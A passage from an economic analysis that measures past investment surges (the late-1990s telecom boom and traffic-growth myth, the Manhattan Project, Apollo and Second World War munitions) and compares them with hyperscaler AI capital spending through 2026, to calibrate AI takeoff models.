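| 2001 | 111.5 | −6% | 302 | 37% |
| 2002 | 72.0 | −35% | 294 | 24% |
| 2003 | 57.0 | −21% | 300 | 19% |

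The fastest year was 2000, which was also the last year of growth. The threshold rule dates the start to 1999, because growth slipped to 10% in 1998. Dating the surge from the Act instead makes it three years longer:

| Entry | Threshold | 1996 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start year | 1999 | 1996 |
| Base | $72 billion, 0.8% of GDP | $47 billion, 0.6% of GDP (Doms's series) |
| Peak growth rate | 29% | 29% |
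| Sustained growth rate | 22% (1997–2000) | 22% (1997–2000) |
| Duration | 1 year | 4 years |
| Peak share | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Fall after the peak | 52% | 52% |

The four-year duration describes the episode better because spending rose throughout those years. The peak share agrees with the figure in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom* (Slok, 2026), though other published figures are lower.

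The sustained rate of 22% a year equals an instantaneous rate of 20%, slightly below the 22% that Davidson used for chip output. It is also about half the rate of the American railroads around 1880 or the electric utilities in the early 1920s. One reason is that the series covers the whole industry, including established phone companies with large routine budgets. Doms found that long-distance fibre companies raised their spending more than any other group, in both dollars and percentage terms, and then cut it the most. The industry total is therefore a conservative guide to how fast spending on a new technology can grow.

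The two spending series show a similar rise but different declines. In Doms's data, listed companies cut spending by 25% in 2001 and reached $49 billion in 2002, 60% below the peak. In USTelecom's data, spending fell only 6% in 2001 and was $72 billion in 2002. Cable companies explain part of the gap, and some bankrupt companies may have dropped out of Compustat. Doms suspected that the Census Bureau's estimate of a 7% drop in 2001 understated the decline, but USTelecom's later series supports the estimate. Both series are uncertain for 2001 because WorldCom, one of the largest carriers, had recorded billions of dollars of operating costs as capital spending.

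### Telecoms within the wider technology boom

The national accounts have a broader measure, business investment in computers, software and communications equipment, which reached $402 billion in 2000. Doms gives these growth rates, before adjusting for prices and comparing the end of each year with the end of the one before:

| Investment | Average, 1995–2000 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
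| All information technology | 14.2% | 15.3% | 16.0% | −16.6% | 0.2% |
| Software | 18.5% | 24.1% | 12.2% | −9.6% | 2.5% |
| Computers | 7.1% | 6.6% | 9.2% | −23.4% | 8.4% |
| Communications equipment | 15.5% | 11.0% | 28.6% | −21.1% | −9.8% |

The broader measure grew more slowly and recovered sooner. In later data, it peaked at 4.6% of GDP at the end of 2000, according to Advisor Perspectives. The telecom surge was therefore a small, volatile part of a much larger rise.

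After adjusting for prices, technology investment grew by 24% a year. This was faster than spending grew, because official prices for this equipment and software fell by about 8% a year. A takeoff model should not use the 24% for spending growth, because the model already counts cheaper computing separately.

Falling prices also explain most of the wider boom. Doms compared actual investment with predictions from the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy, in which companies buy more equipment as it becomes cheaper to own. After adjusting for prices, the model predicted growth of 24.4% a year from 1994 to 1998, and actual growth was 25.2%. Growth did not clearly exceed the prediction until 1999, when the model predicted 14.7% and investment grew by 20.5%. In 2001 the model predicted a rise of 7.9%, but investment fell by about as much.

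Economists disagree about how much the Y2K problem contributed. Many computer systems could not handle dates after 1999. In *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us*, McCarthy credits the repairs with helping to drive spending on computers and software in the late 1990s. Doms estimates that Y2K spending peaked at only $8 billion in 1998, when businesses spent about $305 billion on software and hardware. That is too little to move the total much, unless companies replaced many more machines than they reported.

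Venture capital investment outside health care and biotechnology rose from nearly $18 billion in 1998 to nearly $98 billion in 2000, about 133% a year. But start-ups, including the dot-coms, spent most of their money on things other than technology. If 5% of it went on technology, as Doms assumed, they accounted for less than a twentieth of the increase in technology investment in 2000. A forecaster who used venture funding as a stand-in for capital spending would have overestimated the growth in capital spending several times over.

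Telecom companies, by contrast, accounted for most of that year's increase. McCarthy thinks over-optimistic profit expectations in the communications industries probably caused the surge of 2000, and many of those expectations depended on a mistaken belief about internet traffic.

### The traffic-growth error

The belief that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days was nearly true for a short time. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, estimate that traffic on American internet backbones, the main long-distance links, rose from 16 terabytes a month in December 1994 to about 1,500 in December 1996. That is almost tenfold growth a year, compared with nearly thirteenfold if traffic had doubled every 100 days. From 1997 traffic only about doubled each year, by which they meant growth of between 70% and 150%.

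The difference compounds quickly:

| Years | Growth if traffic doubles every year | Growth if it doubles every 100 days | Second forecast divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 13-fold | 6 |
| 2 | 4-fold | 158-fold | 39 |
| 3 | 8-fold | 1,980-fold | 247 |
| 4 | 16-fold | 24,800-fold | 1,550 |

Internet traffic was 1,500 terabytes a month in December 1996. If it doubled every year, it would have reached 24,000 by December 2000, which is within Coffman and Odlyzko's estimate of 20,000 to 35,000 for that month. If it doubled every 100 days, it would have reached 37 million.

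The claim came from UUNet, WorldCom's internet subsidiary. Dreazen's 2002 *Wall Street Journal* article, *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, traced it to a 1997 white paper that quoted UUNet's chief scientist. The Commerce Department repeated it in 1998, and a UUNet executive was still using a version of it in September 2000. People familiar with UUNet told Dreazen that the company had routinely counted the capacity of its cables as traffic. WorldCom conceded that traffic had rarely, if ever, grown so fast, but denied intending to mislead.

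Simple arithmetic was enough to check the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. Odlyzko showed in *Internet growth* that if traffic had grown at that rate from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, each of 500 million users would have been generating 1.5 million bits a second, day and night. Most users had modems that could send at most 28,000 bits a second, and they used them for less than an hour a day.

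Coffman and Odlyzko had published a correction in 1998, in *The size and growth rate of the internet*. Many experienced engineers also knew the claim was false. When Odlyzko asked them about it in 2010, several said they had kept quiet out of loyalty to colleagues, and one added that the claim helped in internal budget fights, according to a summary Odlyzko sent to their mailing list. At the end of 2000, managers of AT&T's internet service were telling customers that traffic grew tenfold a year, unaware that AT&T researchers estimated it was doubling each year.

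The error can't explain the whole boom, because all five groups of telecom companies in Doms's data raised their spending between 1997 and 2000, including mobile companies, which mainly carried voice calls. But the error does complicate the idea of wake-up. Investors recognised a technology that was real and growing, then committed money based on a growth rate that had ended before most of them invested.

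### Unused fibre and what later used it

In *What caused the telecom crash*, Odlyzko compares supply with demand between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Companies increased the length of fibre in their long-distance networks about fivefold, counting every strand in a cable. Better equipment, which sends many separate beams of light down one fibre, multiplied each fibre's capacity by about 100. Together these raised potential capacity 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

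Demand grew so much less than internet traffic because the internet was only 10% of long-distance bandwidth at the end of 1997. Voice calls made up 45% and were growing 10% a year, and companies' private data lines made up the other 45% and were growing 40% a year. Over four years that gives

(0.10 × 16) + (0.45 × 1.5) + (0.45 × 3.8) = 4.0.

Someone who believed in the 100-day doubling would replace the 16 with 24,800 and expect demand to grow about 2,500-fold, so even a 500-fold increase in capacity would seem too small.

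If the capacity of each fibre had stayed the same, the fivefold increase in fibre would have roughly matched the fourfold growth in demand, without much of a glut. Doms estimates a smaller improvement in the equipment, twentyfold between 1996 and 2000, but even that would have left far too much capacity. Falling costs had encouraged companies to spend more on computers, but the capacity of long-distance fibre improved so much faster than demand grew that there was little reason to build more. A takeoff model should also allow for the possibility that rapid technical progress ends a surge.

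By 2002, companies were using only 2.7% of the fibre they had installed, according to an estimate from the research firm TeleGeography, cited by Dreazen. Not all of the unused fibre was wasted money, because digging is the main expense and it made sense to lay spare strands while the trench was open. Odlyzko (2003) found in *Data Networks are Lightly Utilized, and will Stay that Way* that internet backbones also normally ran at only 10–15% of capacity, partly because operators have to add capacity in large steps. That figure covers only working links, though, whereas most of the unused fibre wasn't connected to any equipment.

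Prices are better evidence of a glut. They fell by an average of 65% a year for two years, to about an eighth of their starting level. One transatlantic cable that had cost $850 million to build sold for $18 million.

Traffic kept growing through the crash. By Odlyzko's estimates, it was seven times as high in December 2003 as in December 2000, although telecom companies halved their spending over that period. *U.S. Telecom Enjoys Wireless Lift*, an InternetNews article from the middle of the decade, reported renewed demand for fibre. Streaming video, smartphones and cloud computing later filled the networks, and some of the cable from the boom was still in use in 2025.

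The industry never spent as much again, even without adjusting for inflation. The highest later figure in USTelecom's *2023 Broadband Capex Report* (2024) is $102 billion, for 2022, and its *2024 Broadband Capex Report* (2025) puts 2024 spending at $90 billion. British railway companies, by contrast, passed their 1839 peak within six years. The telecom record shows that a technology can keep spreading for decades without a second surge in spending on it.

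### How long borrowed money lasted

Many of the new carriers had little revenue, so they raised money by selling shares and "junk" bonds, which pay high interest because the borrower is more likely to default. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel also lent customers money to buy their products. These vendor loans kept orders coming when other lenders might have hesitated, but if a customer failed, its supplier lost both the loan and future sales.

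Worldwide, the industry built up more than $1 trillion of debt, and its shares lost $4 trillion in value, according to Noam (2006). Companies probably borrowed for takeovers as well as networks, so the debt is a poor measure of how much construction depended on loans. The table of spending and revenue allows a rough estimate instead. If American companies had kept capital spending at 26% of revenue, as in 1996, they would have spent about $110 billion less between 1997 and 2001, or roughly a quarter. For the industry as a whole, outside money may have paid for the acceleration more than for the bulk of the spending, though the new carriers depended on it far more heavily.

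Few forecasters expected the downturn. Telecom equipment spending grew 35% in 2000, and investment firms predicted another 20% growth for 2001, IT World Canada reported. Instead, investment in communications equipment fell 21%. Carriers' total spending held up longer, partly because many were locked into two- or three-year contracts to complete their networks, according to an analyst quoted in Lightwave's *Surviving the crunch in capital expenditures*.

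Once too many companies were selling the same capacity, falling prices made their debts impossible to repay. Most of the long-distance data carriers filed for bankruptcy. *Boom, bang, bust in technology investments* (2026), from the World Bank's *World Development Report*, counts 23 telecom bankruptcies, ending with WorldCom's in 2002, the largest in American history at the time. Companies that came out of bankruptcy free of debt could then charge less than rivals that had avoided bankruptcy.

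Lenders and shareholders therefore financed about four years of growth after the Act. Growth exceeded 25% only in the last two of those years, and existing contracts kept spending near its peak for one more. The timing was similar for British railways in the 1840s, where spending peaked three years after the first wave of finance. Neither case supports the idea that a debt-financed surge can last ten years, though two cases can't establish a rule.

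The gap between spending growth and revenue growth suggests why. Between 1996 and 2000, capital spending grew by 21% a year and revenue by 8%, which raised spending from 26% of revenue to 40%. Had both trends continued, spending would have passed 60% of revenue by 2004, before interest and running costs. At Davidson's instantaneous growth rate of 22% a year, with revenue growing at 8%, the share would double every five years. Forecasting a decade of such growth requires assuming either that revenue will grow much faster than telecom revenue did or that investors will let spending quadruple relative to revenue.

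## The Manhattan Project, Apollo and war production

Railway and telecom companies could keep building only while shareholders and lenders were willing to wait for revenue. The governments that paid for the atomic bomb, the Moon landings and the munitions of the Second World War didn't need these projects to earn revenue, so their surges show how fast spending can rise when money is barely a constraint. The bomb and the Moon landings were single projects with fixed goals, whereas war production took over large parts of national economies, and different limits stopped its growth.

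### The Manhattan Project, year by year

The American government spent about $15 million on nuclear fission research from 1939 to 1941, according to Wellerstein's *The Manhattan Project*. In 1944 the Army spent an average of $2.5 million a day on the bomb, so every six days it spent about as much as the government had in those three years.

The yearly figures below combine that daily rate with the published totals:

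| Year | Spending ($ million) | Share of GDP | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 15 at most | 0.01% | Total for 1939–41 |
| 1942 | 25 | 0.02% | Assumed |
| 1943 | 350 | 0.2% | Remainder |
| 1944 | 915 | 0.4% | Daily rate |
| 1945 | 600 | 0.3% | Assumed |
| 1946 | 310 | 0.1% | Difference between two totals |

The Congressional Research Service total of $2.2 billion for 1942–46 exceeds the Brookings total to the end of 1945 by about $310 million, which leaves that amount for 1946. Subtracting 1944 spending as well leaves $975 million for 1942, 1943 and 1945 together. Monthly spending peaked around 1944 and fell rapidly after the autumn of 1945, so spending in 1945 was probably between half and four fifths of the 1944 amount. Spending in 1942 must have been small, because Roosevelt did not give final approval until that December. On these assumptions, 1943 spending could be anywhere from about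 $200 million to $500 million.

These figures are rough, but they settle the disagreement over the peak year in favour of 1944. Spending that year was $915 million, or 0.4% of GDP, which matches the Congressional Research Service's figure for the peak share. The $310 million left for 1946 is far too little for that year to have been the peak.

| Entry | Manhattan Project |
|---|---|
| Start year and rule | 1942, first finance |
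| Base | $15 million at most, 0.01% of GDP |
| Peak growth rate | Over 1,000% (1943) |
| Sustained growth rate | At least 294% (1941–44) |
| Duration | 2 years |
| Peak share | 0.4% |
| Fall after the peak | About 66% by 1946 |

### The small-base effect

Growth of 294% a year, nearly three times the rate of the British railways in the 1840s, is very weak evidence of how fast a large industry can grow, because spending before 1942 was almost zero. Adding $900 million to a $15 million research budget multiplies it by 61, while adding the same amount to an industry that already spends $10 billion a year raises its spending by 9%.

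Measuring from 1943, the first full year of construction, removes most of this effect. Spending grew by about 160% in 1944, though uncertainty about the 1943 figure means the growth could have been anywhere from 80% to 360%. From 1943 to 1945 it grew by an average of only about 31% a year, and by 1946 it was probably below its 1943 level. The project has no three-year period of fast growth from a substantial base.

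Measuring surges in percentage points of GDP avoids the distortion caused by a tiny starting base. Manhattan Project spending rose by 0.4 points in three years, while British railway companies' spending rose by 6.3 points between 1844 and 1847. By this measure the railway surge was about sixteen times as large, although its growth rate was much lower. If spending on a technology that already took 1% of GDP grew at the Manhattan Project's rate of 294% a year, it would reach 61% of GDP in three years, before allowing for economic growth.

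### How one project got ahead of the queue

The Army could expand the project so quickly because it cost little compared with the rest of the war. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, puts its cost at a little under 1% of the roughly $300 billion the United States spent on the war. Tanks cost about three times as much as the bomb, according to Brookings, and the B-29 bomber programme cost about $3 billion.

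Within that larger economy, the bomb project took resources from other users. Wellerstein reports one estimate that it was using more than half of the Army's construction labour and steel in 1943. The Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, used about 1% of the country's electricity. About 500,000 people worked on the project at some point, partly because many left and had to be replaced.

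The government gave each programme a priority rating, which determined who got scarce materials first. The pace of the Manhattan Project's work depended to a great extent on these ratings, according to *General Priorities Program* (1947), part of the project's official Manhattan District History. It describes a "gradual inflation of priorities" during the war, so the project had to keep getting better ratings to hold its place.

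The project is therefore weak evidence about how fast total supply can grow. It could grow very quickly only while it used a small share of the available supply. The same is true of a training run that takes chips from other uses.

The Manhattan Project also spent heavily to guard against technical failure. Nobody knew which method of enriching uranium would work best on a large scale, so the Army built plants for two of the main candidates at once, and these plants accounted for 52% of the project's cost. An early estimate had put the cost of 1942 to 1944 at about $148 million, but the actual figure was probably near $1.3 billion, almost nine times as much. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding without knowing what it was for.

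### Germany recognised the bomb and declined to build it

Lists of investment surges leave out cases in which a government recognised a technology's potential but did not fund it heavily. Germany's wartime fission research is one such case. In early 1942 the German army reviewed the research and judged a weapon technically feasible. It still chose a small reactor programme, because a bomb would be expensive, risky and slow, and German leaders expected to win the war soon. Wellerstein cites careful scholarship that treats this as a decision about resources, although historians have often described it as a scientific failure.

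The United States could have decided the same way. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of American wartime research, at first doubted that a bomb was worth the scientists it would take. British scientists had calculated, too optimistically, that a bomb would need much less enriched uranium than others believed, and in the summer of 1941 they sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to find out why the Americans were doing so little. Bush then took the proposal directly to Roosevelt, who approved it, apparently without consulting anyone else. Wellerstein thinks a more bureaucratic process could easily have delayed or prevented the project.

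The start is also hard to date. Roosevelt approved some uranium research in October 1939, which the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) describes as only the first of many decisions. Moving the start to 1939 would lengthen the duration from two years to five. The shorter figure is more useful to a modeller, since the spending before 1942 paid for research into whether a bomb was possible.

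### Apollo and the space budget

Apollo's spending record is longer than the Manhattan Project's, but no cleaner. The table shows what Congress appropriated for NASA, the American space agency, in each fiscal year, which then ran from July to June. The last column covers only Apollo's direct costs and comes from *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the programme's spacecraft.

| Fiscal year | NASA ($ million) | Growth | Share of GDP | Apollo, direct ($ million) |
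|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 331 | – | 0.1% | – |
| 1960 | 523 | 58% | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 1961 | 964 | 84% | 0.2% | 1 |
| 1962 | 1,825 | 89% | 0.3% | 160 |
| 1963 | 3,674 | 101% | 0.6% | 617 |
| 1964 | 5,100 | 39% | 0.7% | 2,244 |
| 1965 | 5,250 | 3% | 0.7% | 2,615 |
| 1966 | 5,175 | −1% | 0.6% | 2,967 |
| 1967 | 4,968 | −4% | 0.6% | 2,916 |
| 1968 | 4,589 | −8% | 0.5% | 2,556 |
| 1969 | 3,995 | −13% | 0.4% | 2,025 |
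| 1970 | 3,749 | −6% | 0.3% | – |
| 1971 | 3,313 | −12% | 0.3% | – |
| 1972 | 3,310 | 0% | 0.3% | – |
| 1973 | 3,408 | 3% | 0.2% | – |

On the same accounting, Apollo cost about another $3.3 billion from 1970 to 1973.

The Apollo column is unreliable before 1964. In *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, Dreier (2019) rebuilt the programme's costs from NASA's yearly budget submissions and warned against a widely used table whose figures are related to those in this column. The table's 1962 entry includes $108 million for flight tests that NASA proposed but, as far as Dreier could tell, never paid for under Apollo. The table also omits a lot of actual spending before 1964, so it overstates that year's jump. Its NASA totals exclude construction and overheads, so the $4.5 billion often given as the agency's 1966 budget should be about $5.2 billion.

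Dreier also explains why published totals for Apollo differ by billions of dollars. Direct costs came to $20.6 billion. Indirect costs (facilities, salaries and overheads) added $5.2 billion, bringing the total to $25.8 billion, close to the $25.4 billion that NASA reported to Congress in 1973. Indirect costs are enough to explain the gap, so the higher total need not include related missions such as Skylab, as the Congressional Research Service suspected it did.

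| Entry | NASA | Apollo, direct costs |
|---|---|---|
| Start year and rule | 1960, threshold | 1962, first finance |
| Base | $331 million, 0.1% of GDP | $1 million |
| Peak growth rate | 101% (1963) | Not meaningful |
| Sustained growth rate | 92% (1960–63) | 1,209% (1961–64) |
| Duration | 5 years | 4 years |
| Peak share | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Fall after the peak | 13% | 32% |

Apollo's 1,209% growth rate is the most extreme example of the small-base effect, because the calculation starts from a $1 million study budget. NASA's total budget is the better series, although its early growth also came from a low base because the agency was new. From fiscal 1962, the first full year after the decision to go to the Moon, NASA's budget grew by an average of 42% a year for three years, or 35% as an instantaneous rate.

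The distinction between Apollo and NASA also matters for Cotra's spending cap. Cotra's starting figure of 0.75% of GDP fairly describes the American space effort, since NASA's whole budget averaged nearly 0.7% from 1964 to 1967. Apollo alone was well below that level, at 0.4% in its peak year, or perhaps nearer 0.5% with indirect costs.

### Sputnik, Gagarin and Kennedy's decision

American politicians recognised that the Soviet Union was ahead in space. It launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and the United States created NASA the next year. In April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. That month, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, President Kennedy asked whether the country had "a chance of beating the Soviets" to the Moon, and wanted a space programme that promised dramatic results.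 NASA could answer quickly because it had been considering a crewed landing since 1959.

Kennedy's decision does not stand out clearly in the growth rates. NASA's budget grew 84% in fiscal 1961, which was nearly over when Gagarin flew, then 89% and 101% in the next two years. The fast growth had therefore begun after Sputnik, and the commitment to the Moon kept it going as the budget became larger. Anyone fitting a takeoff model with a single wake-up would have to choose between Sputnik and the Moon commitment, which were three and a half years apart.

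Nobody had to show that the Manhattan Project or Apollo would pay for itself. Congressional Research Service analysts made a similar point when they compared the two programs with energy technology research. The government was the only customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket, while new energy technology had to sell in a market. Energy research also had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and federal spending on it peaked at only 0.1% of GDP, despite two oil crises.

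### Why spending fell three years before the landing

Spending on Apollo peaked in 1966, about three years before the first landing in July 1969. It fell before the landing because NASA had already paid for much of the design and testing, and flying a rocket costs less than developing one.

*Chariots for Apollo* reports that spending on the Saturn V, the rocket that carried astronauts to the Moon, fell from $1,177 million in 1966 to $534 million in 1969, and that spending on engine development fell from $166 million in 1965 to $19 million in 1968. In the same breakdown, spending on mission support rose from $210 million in 1966 to $297 million in 1968, far too little to make up the difference. The Planetary Society calls this the classic cost curve of a development project, in which costs peak before the activity the project exists to carry out.

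The United States had spent around nine tenths of Apollo's eventual cost before anyone walked on the Moon. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, puts the cost up to the first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars, and the eventual total at $309 billion, or $338 billion with the related Gemini and robotic programmes.

After the landing, the decline was due to politics rather than engineering. NASA proposed a reusable shuttle, lunar bases and a human mission to Mars, but the Soviet threat no longer seemed pressing, and only a reduced version of the shuttle won approval. In its 1973 budget proposal, NASA stated that Apollo had achieved its planned objectives and needed no further funding. The agency survived with a budget about two thirds of its peak, not adjusted for inflation.

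Apollo's cost in today's terms depends on how it is updated. Dreier, in *Project Apollo 1960 - 1973*, gives about $298 billion after adjusting for inflation, but $655 billion for a programme taking the same share of a recent American economy. The larger figure is the relevant one for setting a ceiling on the size of a future programme.

### Munitions output, 1939–44

War production differs from both projects in scale. Raymond Goldsmith, an economist at the US War Production Board, published estimates in 1946 of the combat munitions that each major country had made, including aircraft, ships, tanks, guns and ammunition. He valued everything at 1944 American prices, so the figures measure physical output without wartime inflation. The growth rates in the last column are the fastest over any three years from 1940 to 1944.

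| Munitions output ($ billion) | 1935–39, yearly average | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | Fastest three-year growth, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 20 | 38 | 42 | 194% |
| Britain | 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 46% |
| Soviet Union | 1.6 | 5 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 14 | 16 | 41% |
| Germany | 2.4 | 6 | 6 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 17 | 42% |

Counts of military aircraft show a similar pattern:

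| Aircraft built (thousands) | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 | 6 | 19 | 48 | 86 | 96 |
| Britain | 8 | 15 | 20 | 24 | 26 | 26 |
| Soviet Union | 10 | 11 | 16 | 25 | 35 | 40 |
| Germany | 8 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 25 | 40 |

The number of aircraft understates the growth in output, especially for Britain and the United States, because factories moved from light aircraft to heavy four-engined bombers.

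American munitions output was $0.3 billion in 1940, the start year used here, or about 0.3% of GDP. It grew fastest in 1942, by 344%, and peaked at 19% of GDP in 1944. No other surge considered here comes near that share, though armies use up most munitions, whereas a railway is a lasting asset. Most of this production stopped when the war ended in 1945.

The small-base effect also applies here. The US growth rate of 194% (108% instantaneous) is so high mainly because the country had hardly rearmed before 1940. US output grew by an average of 45% a year from 1942, the country's first full year at war, to 1944. Britain, the Soviet Union and Germany already had large arms industries in 1940, and their fastest three-year growth rates fall between 41% and 46%. As instantaneous rates, these are 34% to 38%, within the range that Davidson used for wartime munitions.

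The figures for these three very different economies agree so closely partly by luck, because Goldsmith rounded them heavily. They still suggest that an industrial country already producing arms on a large scale could raise output by about 40% a year for three years when its survival was at stake.

By 1944 growth in war production had slowed to 11% in the United States, 14% in the Soviet Union and zero in Britain, which had run out of workers to move into war industry. Germany was still growing at 26% because its fastest expansion had begun later. Weaker demand also contributed to the American slowdown. The Army cut its orders for tanks, and tank output fell by about 40% in 1944.

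### What let factories grow so fast

The United States raised war production quickly at first by converting existing factories. Carmakers stopped producing civilian cars in February 1942 and turned to tanks, trucks, guns and aircraft engines. They already had buildings, power, trained workers and suppliers, and many of their machine tools could cut gun parts as well as car parts. New factories took longer. Ford began work on its Willow Run bomber plant near Detroit in the spring of 1941, delivered few aircraft before 1943 and did not reach its target of about one bomber an hour until 1944.

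**Idle labour** helped the United States more than the other countries. American unemployment fell from about 15% of the labour force in 1940 to about 1% in 1944. Employers also hired millions of women who had not been working for pay. Much of the growth therefore came from using people and machines that the Depression had left idle, which a country can do only once.

State contracts removed the risk to manufacturers of building too much. The American government paid for most of the new war plants, often through a public body called the Defense Plant Corporation, which owned them and leased them to manufacturers. Many contracts covered a company's costs and added a fixed fee. Manufacturers therefore did not have to consider whether demand for bombers would last after the war, whereas telecom companies laying fibre in 1999 should have considered whether there would be enough demand for it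 in later years.

**Rationing** kept civilians from competing with war production for materials. From 1943 the War Production Board divided steel, copper and aluminium among the main military and civilian programmes. Households could buy only limited amounts of petrol, tyres and some foods. The Soviet Union went furthest, cutting civilian consumption to a bare minimum. This helped it raise munitions output by about a third in 1942, even though it had lost much of its western industry to the German invasion and moved many factories east. American and British supplies of food and trucks also helped.

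The chip industry lacks the first two advantages. A car plant has neither the clean rooms nor the machines needed to print advanced chips, and only ASML makes the most advanced of those machines. Only factories that already make other chips could be converted. Unemployed workers can help build a chip factory, but running one takes engineers with years of experience. Expansion would therefore be more like building Willow Run than converting Detroit's car plants, and it would take several years from the decision to reach full output.

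In principle, a government or a rich enough customer could promise to buy a chip factory's output before anyone builds the factory. Governments could also ration electricity, equipment and skilled construction workers so that chip factories and data centres get them first. These measures make companies more willing to expand and direct more existing resources towards chips, but they don't shorten the time needed to train an engineer. The wartime rates of 41% to 46% are therefore better treated as an upper limit for chip output than as a central estimate.

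### A project that finishes and a mobilisation that runs short

The cost of the task determines total spending on a project like Apollo. Spending rises while the hard technical problems remain and falls once engineers have solved them, even if the government is willing to pay more. A forecaster needs the total cost and the schedule, and can take the shape of the spending curve from past projects. Crash programmes concentrate their spending far more than long ones. The peak year accounted for about 42% of the Manhattan Project's five-year cost, compared with about 15% of Apollo's direct cost over fourteen years.

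A mobilisation has no such total. Allied governments would have bought more aircraft in 1942 at almost any price, but factory capacity limited how many they could get. Growth slowed as countries ran out of spare workers, materials and factories they could convert, and output then levelled off at a high share of GDP. Peace eventually ended the demand, but in Britain growth had stopped more than a year earlier.

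Extra money would have bought more for the Manhattan Project than for war production as a whole. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, could have used it to try another enrichment method and outbid other programmes for steel, because the rest of the war economy was more than a hundred times larger. If all munitions programmes had received twice the money in 1943, they would mostly have bid against each other for the same steel and workers, so spending would have risen much more than output.

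War production fits the first part of the path that takeoff models assume, in which spending rises and then levels off at a ceiling, though it reached its plateau within about four years. The Manhattan Project and Apollo do not fit this path, because their spending fell soon after the peak. A modeller who takes a ceiling from Apollo and holds spending there for a decade assumes that engineers get a new goal each time they reach one, but NASA asked for a new goal after 1969 and did not get it.

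## AI spending since 2022, measured the same way

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, the five hyperscalers, together spent $150 billion on long-lived assets in 2023, slightly less than the year before. By October 2026, their spending forecasts for that year totaled about $795 billion. This surge is still under way, so its record sheet has no final peak or fall.

### The five-company series

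Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, compiled yearly capital spending from company filings and forecasts, as an input to an economic model:

| Year | Spending ($ billion) | Growth | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | – | 0.6% |
| 2023 | 150 | −3% | 0.5% |
| 2024 | 226 | 51% | 0.8% |
| 2025 | 381 | 69% | 1.2% |
| 2026, forecast in June | 755 | 98% | 2.4% |
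| 2026, updated in October | 795 | 109% | 2.5% |
| 2027, estimate in June | 1,090 | 44% on the June forecast | 3.4% |

The October update uses the companies' latest forecasts, which *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists as $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Alphabet, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. The update takes the midpoint of each range and keeps the June figure of $65 billion for Oracle.

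The five companies' 109% growth in 2026 is probably too high, because Microsoft's figures up to 2025 cover years ending in June, while its $170 billion forecast is for calendar 2026. Its last increase therefore spans 18 months instead of 12. Microsoft spent about $35 billion in the September quarter of 2025, so its total for that calendar year must have been well above the $65 billion in the series. If it was $120 billion, the five companies' growth in 2026 falls to 82%.

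Quarterly results avoid most of this problem. The Oracle figures come from 凤凰网科技's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026) and cover June to August.

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 ($ billion) | A year earlier ($ billion) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 36.1 | 118% |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 24.0 | 114% |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 34.8 | 30% |
| Meta | 34.9 | 19.4 | 80% |
| Oracle | 28.5 | 8.5 | 235% |
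| Total | 238.7 | 122.8 | 94% |

The record sheet so far:

| Entry | AI, five companies |
|---|---|
| Start year and rule | 2024, threshold |
| Base | $150 billion, 0.5% of GDP |
| Peak growth rate | 80–110% (2026, forecast) |
| Sustained growth rate | 74% (2023–26, forecast) |
| Duration | 2 years so far |
| Peak share | 2.5% so far |
| Fall after the peak | None yet |

The sustained rate of 74% a year is equivalent to an instantaneous rate of 56%. Mismatched years affect the sustained rate less than they affect the single-year figure. If the 2023 total were 10% higher, the sustained rate would be 69%.

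A larger uncertainty is how much of the $150 billion went to AI, since it also paid for Amazon's warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing. If, for illustration, $100 billion a year went to these other things throughout, AI spending would have risen from $50 billion in 2023 to $695 billion in 2026, or 140% a year. Wachter and Wachter use the whole 2022 total as their pre-boom figure and acknowledge that the true AI base was smaller. The 74% is therefore a conservative estimate of growth in AI spending itself, but it is safer to extrapolate because it depends less on a small starting figure.

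None of the companies has given a figure for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four largest spenders will probably reach a trillion dollars. Analysts forecast that the sector's spending will rise 52%, from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to S&P Global figures that Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. Wachter and Wachter's figure of $1,090 billion would now be a rise of only 37%, because the 2026 total has gone up since June.

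They built that estimate company by company from contracts, leases and capacity targets. Their assumption of $105 billion for Oracle already looks high, since the company's own forecast for the year to May 2027 is $90–95 billion, according to Holloway (2026), in *Oracle Q1 Results*. On all these numbers, growth is slower in 2027 than in 2026. Slok, the chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, reports a consensus that hyperscaler spending will then stay at roughly 3% of GDP until 2029. If so, the fast growth that began in 2024 will have lasted about three years.

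### Why the shares of GDP disagree

The 2.5% figure for the five companies is their worldwide spending divided by American GDP. World GDP is about four times as large, so the same spending is about 0.6% of it, far below the 10% ceiling in Davidson's model.

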